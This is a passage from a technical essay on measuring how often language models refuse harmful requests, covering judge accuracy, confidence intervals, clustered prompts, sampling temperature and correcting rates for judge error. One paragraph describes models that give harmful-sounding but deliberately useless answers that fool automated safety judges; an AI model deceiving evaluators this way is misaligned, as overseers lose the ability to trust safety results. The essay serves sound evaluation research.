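With 47% refusals, this gives the reported accuracy of 77.5%. The same phrase list would be about 90% accurate with 16% refusals and about 64% accurate with 80%. Phrase matching may therefore have high accuracy only because the sample contained few refusals for it to miss. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to report because they do not depend directly on the share of refusals.

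Phrase lists can be particularly misleading when someone compares a model before and after altering it. Joad and colleagues altered their models in several ways and found that the versions refused about equally often but in different styles. Some cited a policy, while others asked for missing context or changed the subject. Measured with a phrase list, such a change of style could look like a fall in refusals.

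### Is refusal easier to judge than harm?

A judge labelling refusals has to determine whether the response delivers what the user asked for. Labelling harm may also require checking whether the content is correct, whether someone could use it, and how dangerous the result would be. Harm should therefore be harder to label, and most of the evidence supports this, though much of it is indirect.

Quan and colleagues provide the clearest case. They counted refusals and also used programs to predict whether the protein sequences that the models produced were plausible and toxic. They also asked language models to judge harm by reading the responses. The best of these judges recognised only 17.5% of the sequences that the programs had flagged, whereas GPT-4o had recognised 89% of refusals. This is an extreme example, because protein sequences mean little to most human readers either. The programs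 also only make predictions, so a flagged sequence isn't necessarily a working toxin.

In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help in breaking unjust or absurd rules. A GPT-5.4 judge classified each response as helping, refusing outright or deflecting, and also decided whether the model recognised the reasons for thinking that the rule didn't deserve obedience. Kappa was about 0.9 for the classification and between 0.5 and 0.6 for the recognition of reasons. This supports only the broader point that judges do better on what a response does than on subtler questions about its content, because recognising a flaw in a rule is different from recognising harm.

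*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that take spoken requests, using phrase matching to measure refusals and a language model to judge whether responses were unsafe. In an audit of 500 responses, the language model labelled 43 safe responses as unsafe and 3 unsafe responses as safe. Because the errors were so one-sided, they raised the measured unsafe rate in the sample by 8 percentage points. The judge's overall accuracy was about 91%, slightly better than the SORRY-Bench judge's accuracy on refusals, so the audit does not show that harm is harder to judge than refusal.

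Refusals are easy to judge only when the model refuses openly. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov et al., 2025) describes models that respond to harmful requests with answers that sound harmful but are useless, and these answers fool automated judges. Such an answer is a refusal under the definition used here, because the user doesn't get the harmful content, but a judge without knowledge of the subject will label the confident, detailed reply as compliance. To label it correctly, the judge would have to check whether the content is real, which is the hard part of judging harm.

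A useless answer may be deceptive, or the model may simply be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of automated safety judges, cites earlier studies by Mei and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues, which found that judges relied more on malicious-sounding language than on real harmful knowledge, and that many answers that appeared to comply were made up or had no practical use. An evaluator has to decide whether a sincere but incompetent answer counts as compliance. Most refusal tests count it, because they measure what the model was willing to do. But it is very hard to tell from the text alone whether a useless answer is sincere.

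### Judges that perform close to chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the strongest challenge to the reassuring figures above. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, either plainly or with one of several jailbreak techniques. The StrongREJECT judge scored every response, and people then labelled only those it rated harmful, with a score above 0.5.

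Labellers rated each response from 1 to 5. A 1 was an open refusal, a 2 an indirect refusal and a 3 partial compliance, and anything from 3 upwards counted as harmful. They ignored whether the content was accurate, so the boundary between 2 and 3 is close to the one between refusal and compliance. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves, and labellers hired through the company Labelbox did another 4,272 after passing a short test. The researchers checked 90 of the responses the hired labellers had rated, and agreed with them on whether the response was harmful in 95% of cases.

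For the main test, the researchers selected 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right half the time. Four other judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier) were on average only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests, and at best 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

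Changing the score above which a response counts as harmful did not solve the problem. The usual check is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 means the judge ranks them no better than chance. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's value ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers made the request.

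These results don't contradict the accuracies of 90% and above, because the researchers removed the easy cases before anyone labelled a response. Suppose one judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses as harmful. A second judge might be right about 98% of the 900 unflagged responses, most of which are plain refusals, and about 50% of the flagged ones. Its accuracy on the whole set would still be about 93%. The figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only the cases that remained, not a whole prompt set, so they are unsuitable for adjusting a refusal rate.

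We also can't tell from the sample how often StrongREJECT was right about the responses it flagged, because the paper's figures conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses, but gives their shares as 78% and 22%, so either the counts or the percentages must be swapped. Some of the disagreement between the other judges and the human labels may come from differences in definition. LlamaGuard-3 and Aegis-Guard are general safety classifiers, and a response can partly comply with a request without breaking the rules they were trained on.

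The audit is still a serious warning, because the flagged responses determine the measured compliance rate. It applies most directly to models that refuse most requests, where a few doubtful responses can make up a large part of the apparent compliance. If a model openly complies with 84 prompts out of 100, a harmfulness judge would flag most of its responses for good reason, and other judges would probably do much better than chance on them. The doubtful cases would be the partial, confused or evasive responses, which it would be sensible to have people read.

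Some requests produced many more doubtful responses than others. Keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best raised their average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. This makes the labels more trustworthy but changes what the test measures, since the discarded requests may involve kinds of harm that the evaluator cares about. Judge accuracy can also differ between harm categories, so a difference in refusal rates between two categories could partly result from judging errors.

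### Unfamiliar models

A judge that works well on one model may do worse on another whose refusals or answers look different. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, responses from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge than those from the larger ones. The paper cites a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found that safety classifiers tend to be overconfident, and that their confidence becomes less reliable when the responses come from different models.

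In Quan and colleagues' validation sample, the SORRY-Bench judge mislabelled 13 of 106 compliances as refusals, or about 12%. Yet it labelled none of the 6,310 responses from ten of the 32 models as refusals. If it mislabelled compliances equally often on every model, it would have produced more than 700 false refusals among those responses. Quan and colleagues don't point this out, but the errors in their validation sample must have come from particular models or particular kinds of response.

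The validation sample also had a higher share of refusals than the full data. The judge labelled half of the sample as refusals, but the average refusal rate across the 32 models was about 20%. The sample's 200 responses amount to about six per model, which is far too few to measure the judge's errors on any one model. An evaluator studying one model should therefore validate the judge on that model's own responses.

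Style can affect language-model judges as well as phrase lists. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who found that adding an apologetic opening to a response shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. A judge with this weakness could mistake a compliant response that opens with an apology for a refusal, or treat a blunt refusal as less safe than a polite one. Because apologies have become less common, this is more of a concern for judges trained on examples from older models.

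A judge might also treat responses differently if it knows which model wrote them, so Pattison and colleagues removed the model's name before passing responses to GPT-5.4. Preliminary tests with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge gave similar results. Removing the name is easy, but it doesn't hide a distinctive writing style.

### Panels of judges

Some evaluators use several judges and take a vote, as the biology benchmark RefusalBench does with three. In principle this can help a great deal. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

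0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote would make fewer than a third as many errors as a single judge. But if all three make the same errors, the majority is also right only 90% of the time, and the two extra judges add expense without improving accuracy.

Judges often make the same errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that averaging the scores of several judges did not produce a clear match with human ratings. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. If their errors had been independent, each judge would have been about as accurate on responses that the other three had mislabelled as it was overall, but one judge was right on only 17% of them.

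Li and colleagues' results suggest a milder version of the same problem on ordinary responses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a kappa of 0.873 with each other, slightly higher than either had with the human labels. If their errors were unrelated, they would be expected to disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with people, because each adds its own mistakes. They probably misread some of the same responses, though the human labels may have been wrong in a few of those cases. Each judge made only about five errors, so it is hard to say more.

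If a panel counts a response as a refusal when any one judge does, it misses fewer refusals but wrongly labels more responses as refusals. Requiring all the judges to agree has the opposite effect. Adding a phrase list to a panel that requires unanimity would be a particularly poor choice, because any refusal whose wording isn't on the list would then count as compliance.

A panel of judges is more useful for deciding which responses people should read. Disagreement between judges often points to an ambiguous response or an unclear labelling rule, and a person can settle it. The evaluator should also have someone read a random sample of the responses on which the judges agree, since errors they all share would otherwise go unnoticed. With 100 prompts and one response to each, two people can read every response.

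## How uncertain is a result of 16 refusals in 100?

If a model refuses 16 of 100 prompts, its true refusal rate on prompts of that kind probably lies between about 10% and 24%. This range assumes that the judge labelled every response correctly and that the prompts are unrelated. Judge errors and multiple versions of the same request both add uncertainty.

### What the uncertainty is about

A repeated test can give a different count of refusals because it uses different prompts or because the model responds differently to the same prompts. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between prompts data noise and the variation between responses to the same prompt prediction noise.

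Suppose Model A always refuses the same 16 prompts and always complies with the other 84, while Model B refuses every prompt with a probability of 16%. If the evaluator asks the same 100 prompts again, Model A will refuse exactly 16 of them, and Model B will usually refuse somewhere between 9 and 23. But if the evaluator asks 100 new prompts from the same source, the two counts will vary equally, because either model has a 16% chance of refusing each new prompt. An interval for new prompts is therefore the same for both models, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which one the real model resembles.

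Someone who cares only about those 100 prompts can ignore data noise. Wang gives the example of a driving test with a published list of questions. A held-out set is usually meant to estimate how the model treats requests like the ones in the set. For this purpose, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population "generalized accuracy".

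The 100 prompts are not a random sample of all harmful requests. People write harmful prompts, copy them from older sets or generate them with a model, and nobody has a list of all possible requests to sample from. A confidence interval covers only the variation from getting these 100 prompts instead of another 100 from the same process. It doesn't cover differences between benchmarks, which can be much larger, as they were for GPT-3.5 on SORRY-Bench and HarmBench.

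### The standard error

The standard error measures how much the refusal rate would typically vary from one set of 100 prompts to the next. To derive it, give each response the value 1 if it is a refusal and 0 if it isn't. If the true refusal rate is *p*, this value has a mean of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent values add up, so the number of refusals among *n* prompts has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the count by *n* to get a rate divides the variance by *n*², and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

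SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The evaluator doesn't know the true refusal rate, *p*, and so uses the observed rate, *p̂* = 0.16, in its place. This gives a standard error of √(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 100) = 0.0367, or 3.7 percentage points.

### Four 95% intervals

The simplest interval assumes that the observed rate follows a normal distribution around the true one. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so the interval is

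*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) ÷ *n*)

or 16% ± 7.2 points. This is also known as the Wald interval. Its weakness is that it calculates the standard error from the observed rate, which may be wrong. A test that happens to produce too few refusals also produces too small a standard error.

The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true rates are compatible with the result. It includes every rate *p* for which the observed 16% is no more than 1.96 standard errors away, using the standard error that *p* itself would produce. Solving for *p* gives

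(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. The midpoint is 17.3% instead of 16%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the shift as the effect of adding about four imaginary observations to the data, half of them successes and half failures. With 100 real observations this moves the midpoint only slightly, and with 1,000 it would hardly matter.

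The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the true refusal rate were at the interval's lower limit, a test of 100 prompts would produce 16 or more refusals only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, the test would produce 16 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, but it is usually a little wider than it needs to be for 95% coverage.

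A Bayesian interval is calculated by updating a prior belief about the rate with the data. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the rate after *S* refusals in *n* prompts has a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *n* − *S*) distribution. For 16 in 100 this is Beta(17, 85), and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. Unlike the other three, this interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate, if one accepts the prior.

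| Method | 16 refusals in 100 | 0 refusals in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 8.8% to 23.2% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 10.1% to 24.4% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 9.4% to 24.7% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 10.1% to 24.4% | 0.0% to 3.6% |

For 16 refusals, the choice of method moves the limits by little more than a point. For zero refusals, the normal approximation fails completely, because its standard error is zero and it implies certainty. The exact upper limit is the rate at which 100 prompts in a row would draw no refusal with a probability of 2.5%:

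1 − 0.025^(1/100) = 3.6%

A team that alters a model and then sees no refusals in 100 prompts therefore can't rule out that the model still refuses one prompt in 30. The team would need 368 prompts without a refusal to bring the upper limit below 1%.

### Which interval to use

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated evaluations with known true rates. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation in large samples.) They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations for each rate and sample size. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even in smaller samples.

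Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, reached a similar conclusion with a different set of true rates, from 2% to 98%. At 100 items, the normal interval contained the true rate 91.3% of the time and the Wilson interval 94.6%. Arawjo recommends Wilson for binary data. A Bayesian variant called the Jeffreys interval did equally well, and Arawjo preferred Wilson only to keep to one school of statistics. When Arawjo drew samples of 100 from real benchmark results, the normal interval did well, at 94.9%. It seems to fail mainly when the rate is close to 0 or 1, and a team that wants no refusals is aiming for a rate close to 0.

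If the true refusal rate is 16%, the normal interval contains it in about 92% of tests and the Wilson interval in about 96%, by binomial calculation. When the normal interval misses the true rate, it is usually too low. It lies entirely below the true rate in about 6% of tests and entirely above it in just over 1%. The Wilson interval is no harder to calculate and is available in standard software, so there is little reason to use anything else for a single refusal rate.

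Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap for small samples, as do Bowyer and colleagues. This popular method resamples the observed results thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates. Arawjo found that it covered the true rate about as poorly as the normal interval. For example, if the original 100 responses include no refusals, every resample will also have none, so the interval will run from 0% to 0%.

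### How many prompts are enough

Turning the normal formula around gives the number of prompts needed for a margin of error *m*:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *m*²

The evaluator has to guess *p* in advance. A guess of 50% gives the largest sample, so it is the safe choice when the evaluator knows nothing about the model.

| Margin of error | Prompts if the rate is near 16% | Prompts if the rate is near 50% |
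|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 207 | 385 |
| ±3 points | 574 | 1,068 |
| ±2 points | 1,291 | 2,401 |

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many prompts. A set of 440 prompts, the size of SORRY-Bench, gives a margin of about 3.4 points at a refusal rate of 16%. That is large enough to distinguish a model that refuses 16% from one that refuses 30%, but not to track changes of a point or two between versions. The refusal rate for a single category is much less certain because it is based on far fewer prompts.

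### Comparing two models

Suppose that Model A refuses 16 of 100 prompts and Model B refuses 8. If each model answered a different set of prompts, the evaluator has to treat the results as independent. The combined refusal rate is 12%, and if both models truly refused at that rate, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.12 × 0.88 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.046

The observed difference of 8 points is 1.74 times the standard error. Two models with the same true rate would differ by at least this much about 8% of the time, so the *p*-value is 0.08. Fisher's exact test, a more cautious method for small counts, gives 0.13. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05, so Model A's observed rate could be twice Model B's by chance.

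The evaluator can learn more if both models answered the same prompts, because some prompts draw refusals from almost any model and others from almost none. Comparing the models prompt by prompt removes this shared variation. McNemar's test uses only the prompts that one model refused and the other did not. If the models have equal refusal rates, Model A is as likely as Model B to be the one that refused each of these prompts.

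Suppose Model B refused 8 of the 16 prompts that Model A refused and no others. All 8 disagreements then go the same way, and the exact two-sided *p*-value is 2 × 0.5⁸, or 0.008. If instead Model A alone refused 11 prompts and Model B alone refused 3, the totals are still 16 and 8, but the *p*-value rises to 0.06.

| Refused by A only | Refused by B only | Exact McNemar *p* | Mid-*p* | 95% interval for the difference |
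|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 2.0 to 13.7 points |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 | 0.035 | 0.3 to 15.4 points |

The exact test tends to be too cautious, so Arawjo recommends the mid-*p* variant, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. The intervals in the table use the Bonett-Price method, which Arawjo also recommends. It adds one to each of the two disagreement counts and two to the number of prompts before applying a normal-approximation formula. With 11 and 3 disagreements, the two versions of McNemar's test give *p*-values on either side of 0.05. An evaluator should therefore choose the test before seeing the results, and shouldn't read much into whether such a result falls above or below 0.05.

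Checking whether the two models' separate intervals overlap can't replace either test. The Wilson intervals, 10.1% to 24.4% for Model A and 4.1% to 15.0% for Model B, overlap whether the paired *p*-value is 0.008 or 0.06. Readers can't calculate the paired *p*-value from the totals alone, so evaluators who want others to compare models should publish the label for each prompt.

The software package *evalci* (2026) calculates in advance how many items a test needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. With separate prompt sets and true refusal rates of 16% and 8%, the standard formula for two proportions gives about 258 prompts per model. With 100 prompts per model, the chance of a significant result is only about 40%, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the models refuse at the same rate.

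The risk of a false finding grows with the number of comparisons. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, and if all had the same true refusal rate, around six pairs would still differ at the 0.05 level by chance. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair, including those a researcher might leave out of the paper.

### Related prompts

The formulas so far treat each prompt as a separate piece of evidence, but prompts are often related. If a set contains the same request in five wordings, a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others, so the five prompts provide less information than five unrelated ones would. Statisticians call such a group a cluster.

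For clusters of equal size *m*, the variance grows by a factor of about

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the results for two prompts in the same cluster. Suppose the 100 prompts are 20 requests in five wordings each. If ρ is 0.5, the variance triples, and the standard error rises from 3.7 to 6.3 points. If the model always treats all five wordings alike, ρ is 1 and the standard error is 8.2 points, the same as for a test with only 20 prompts.

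Miller measured the effect on tests of ability, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. On MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times the naive one. On RACE-H, a reading test with fewer questions per passage, the difference was 10%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models were 40% to 60% too small.

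Collections of harmful prompts often have this structure. MalwareBench, for example, has eleven versions of each request, for a total of 3,520 prompts. For a model that refuses 16% of them, the standard error would be 0.6 points if its responses were independent, and 2.0 points if it responded to all eleven versions of a request in the same way. Rewriting a request does change some responses, so the true standard error is between these two values, and the evaluator has to estimate it from the data.

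One way to do this is to calculate a clustered standard error, which adds the correlations within each cluster to the usual formula. Another is to resample whole requests with all their wordings, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with paraphrased questions. Neither works well with few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, normal intervals with clustered standard errors still contained the true rate too rarely, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters performed well at every size they tried. Anglin's simulations suggest a simpler fix, which is to use the effective number of observations in the formula and replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier based on the number of clusters, about 2.09 for 20 clusters.

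### Fixed category shares

Related prompts make a result less certain than the simple formula implies, but a fixed mix of categories makes it more certain. In the running example, the model refuses 8 of the 10 explicit prompts and 8 of the 90 others. The simple formula allows for another set of 100 containing 6 or 14 explicit prompts, which would by itself change the refusal rate. The number of explicit prompts can't vary like this if the evaluator decided in advance to include exactly 10.

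The standard error then comes from adding up the uncertainty within each category:

SE = √(Σ *W*² × *r*(1 − *r*) ÷ *k*)

where *W* is a category's share of the set, *r* is its refusal rate and *k* is its number of prompts. For the running example this is

√(0.1² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10 + 0.9² × 0.089 × 0.911 ÷ 90) = 0.030

or 3.0 points instead of 3.7. A third of the variance came from the mix of categories. The approximate 95% interval narrows to between 10% and 22%.

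This gain is valid only if the evaluator fixed the shares before the test. Someone who sorts the prompts into refused and accepted topics after reading the responses could make the standard error almost as small as they like. The narrower interval also applies only to sets in which 10% of the prompts are explicit.

### Asking the same prompt more than once

When an evaluator collects several responses to each prompt, the result becomes more stable, but often not by much. Let *q* be the probability that the model refuses a particular prompt. With *K* responses per prompt, the variance of the overall rate is

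(variance of *q* between prompts + average of *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*

Repeating the prompts reduces only the prediction noise, which is the part divided by *K*. Suppose the model always refuses 10 of the 100 prompts, refuses another 12 half of the time and never refuses the other 78, so its expected refusal rate is 16%. If the same prompts were rerun, prediction noise alone would make the count vary with a standard deviation of about 1.7. The table instead shows the standard error for new prompts of the same kind.

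| Design | Total responses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, one response each | 100 | 3.7 points |
| 100 prompts, five responses each | 500 | 3.3 points |
| 100 prompts, unlimited responses | – | 3.2 points |
| 500 prompts, one response each | 500 | 1.6 points |

For this model, 400 extra responses are far more useful if they come from new prompts than from the original 100. An evaluator who treats five responses to each of 100 prompts as 500 independent results would get a standard error of 1.6 points, half the correct figure. Miller recommends averaging the responses to each prompt first, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages.

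Repeating each prompt can be more useful when comparing two models on the same prompts. Pairing removes much of the variation between prompts, so prediction noise makes up more of the remaining noise. Wang found that prediction noise typically exceeded data noise in paired comparisons on tests of ability. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing with repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. Repetition may help less when measuring refusals if models are more consistent about refusing than about solving problems.

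### How often responses flip

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this consistency directly. It tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (starting values for the random draw). Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled the responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

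Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 responses. Some of these prompts switched only between refusal and partial compliance. The average share across models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counted as refusal.

Flips became more common as the temperature rose. The table shows, for each temperature, the share of prompts whose five responses received more than one of the three labels.

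| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Flips can occur even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the likeliest token, because small rounding differences on graphics processors can change the text. Larsen attributes part of the remaining flips to the judge. At that temperature, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts, but the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of those sets, compared with only 1 of 643 for Llama. The flip rates therefore somewhat overstate the models' own inconsistency, and Larsen had no human labels to correct them with.

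These percentages also depend on how many responses each prompt gets, because one odd response in 20 is enough to count as a flip. With a larger Llama model as the judge, a single response from Llama matched the most common label among all 20 for 92.5% of prompts. Larsen describes the other 7.5% as misclassified, but the overall refusal rate can be off by much less than that, because errors in opposite directions cancel. The most common label is also a poor target for estimating a rate. If a model refuses a prompt 40% of the time, that prompt should add 0.4 to the expected number of refusals, but a majority vote adds nothing.

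The least stable prompts were mostly requests for copyrighted text. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% fell below Larsen's stability threshold of 16 matching labels out of 20, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. A set without copyright requests would probably show fewer flips. All four models also refused in 78.5% to 92.5% of their responses, so the figures may not carry over to a model that complies with 84 prompts out of 100. An evaluator can easily check by running the same 100 prompts several times.

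In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, researchers took prompts that seven models had refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten responses to each at a much higher temperature, 2.0. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. But for 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten responses was coherent and didn't refuse. The prompts included harmless ones that the models had refused by mistake, so these figures don't describe harmful requests alone.

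Miller advises against testing at temperature 0 to remove noise, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. In the simplest case, temperature 0 turns a prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time into one that it always refuses, and a prompt that it refuses 40% of the time into one that it never refuses. Reruns then give the same results, but refusal rates vary more from prompt to prompt, and the average may change. In one of Miller's examples, the average score rises from 67% to 75% solely because of the temperature change. If users will run the model at temperature 1.0, an evaluator should measure its refusal rate there and average several responses per prompt if noise is a problem.

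## How much can judge errors change the result?

If a phrase list labels 16 of 100 responses as refusals, the true refusal rate could be about 23%, but if the SORRY-Bench judge labels 16 as refusals, the true rate could be about 5%. These estimates correct for the errors that Quan and colleagues found when they compared both judges with human labels on 200 responses. Both estimates are very uncertain, and they hold only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model. With just 100 responses, it is usually better to read them all.

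### From the true rate to the reported rate

A judge's reported refusals include responses from two groups. It correctly flags some of the true refusals, and it wrongly flags some of the compliances. Let *t* be the true refusal rate, *Se* the judge's sensitivity and *Sp* its specificity. True refusals make up a share *t* of the responses, and the judge flags a fraction *Se* of them. Compliances make up the remaining 1 − *t*, and the judge flags a fraction 1 − *Sp* of those. The share it flags in total is therefore

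*f* = *Se* × *t* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *t*)

The phrase list had a sensitivity of 0.564 and a specificity of 0.962. The SORRY-Bench judge had 0.926 and 0.877, and GPT-4o, the third judge, had 0.894 and 0.981. The table shows the refusal rate each judge would report, on average, for models with different true refusal rates.

| True refusal rate | Phrase list | SORRY-Bench judge | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
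| 0% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 16.3% | 6.3% |
| 16% | 12.2% | 25.1% | 15.9% |
| 50% | 30.1% | 52.4% | 45.6% |
| 80% | 45.9% | 76.5% | 71.9% |

Every judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the rate at which the two kinds of error cancel:

(1 − *Sp*) ÷ ((1 − *Sp*) + (1 − *Se*))

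For a model that refuses 16% of prompts, the measured refusal rate would be about 8% with the phrase list, 15% with GPT-4o and 62% with the SORRY-Bench judge. GPT-4o's figure is almost exactly right, but partly by luck, since it would give 72% for a model that refuses 80%.

### Correcting 16 in 100

The evaluator knows *f* and wants *t*. Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives *f* = *t* × (*Se* + *Sp* − 1) + (1 − *Sp*), and solving for *t* gives

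*t* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

This formula comes from epidemiology, where researchers use imperfect screening tests to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), which showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

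The denominator is again Youden's *J*, this time for the judge: the share of refusals it flags minus the share of compliances it flags. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the formula fails when the two shares are equal, because the denominator is then zero. Such a judge flags the same number of responses however many prompts the model refuses, so its count contains no information about the true refusal rate.

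For the phrase list, 16 flagged responses in 100 give

(0.16 + 0.962 − 1) ÷ (0.564 + 0.962 − 1) = 0.232

and for the SORRY-Bench judge they give

(0.16 + 0.877 − 1) ÷ (0.926 + 0.877 − 1) = 0.046

or 4.7% with unrounded error rates. The same calculation shows how many of the 16 are likely to be real refusals and how many refusals the judge probably missed.

| Per 100 responses, 16 of them flagged | Phrase list | SORRY-Bench judge | GPT-4o |
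|---|---|---|---|
| True refusals flagged | 13.1 | 4.3 | 14.4 |
| Compliances flagged | 2.9 | 11.7 | 1.6 |
| Refusals missed | 10.1 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Corrected refusal rate | 23.2% | 4.7% | 16.1% |

About 12 of the 16 responses that the SORRY-Bench judge flags as refusals would not be refusals. The chance that a flagged response is a real refusal would be only 27% for this judge, compared with 82% for the phrase list. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls this chance the positive predictive value.

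### Why the more accurate judge can do worse

The SORRY-Bench judge needs a larger correction than the phrase list, even though it classified 90% of the validation responses correctly and the phrase list only 77.5%. Those accuracy figures come from a set in which 47% of the responses were refusals. When a model mostly complies, the judge has many more chances to mark a compliance as a refusal than to miss a refusal. With 95 compliances and 5 refusals, a false-alarm rate of 12.3% produces nearly 12 false refusals, more than twice the number of real ones.

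The phrase list mainly errs by missing refusals, which matters little when a model rarely refuses. If its error rates hold, it is the more accurate of the two judges when fewer than about 19% of responses are refusals. Phrase lists still aren't a good choice in general, because their sensitivity depends heavily on how a model words its refusals. But an evaluator studying a mostly compliant model should choose a judge mainly for its specificity.

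The same problem occurs outside refusal measurement. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments on scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Correcting for the judge's errors changed the result by less than one percentage point where the judge had found about 20% of pairs similar, and by more where it had found 5% to 8%. By the formula above, a raw rate of 5% from that judge would correspond to a true rate of about 2%.

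### Uncertainty in the error rates

The corrected rates are less certain than the raw ones because dividing by *J* also magnifies the sampling error. Without correction, the standard error of 16 in 100 is 3.7 points. Dividing by the phrase list's *J* of 0.526 raises it to 7.0 points, even if the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity exactly.

In practice, the evaluator can only estimate the judge's error rates, as Anglin stresses. The SORRY-Bench judge wrongly labeled 13 of 106 compliances as refusals, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 80% to 93% for its specificity. At 80%, the judge would label 20 of every 100 responses as refusals even if the model never refused.

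The delta method combines these sources of uncertainty. It approximates the formula for *t* by a straight line near the estimated values, so that each input's variance counts in proportion to the square of its effect on *t*. Lee and colleagues give the result:

Var(*t*) = [*f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*) ÷ *m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*) ÷ *m*₁] ÷ *J*²

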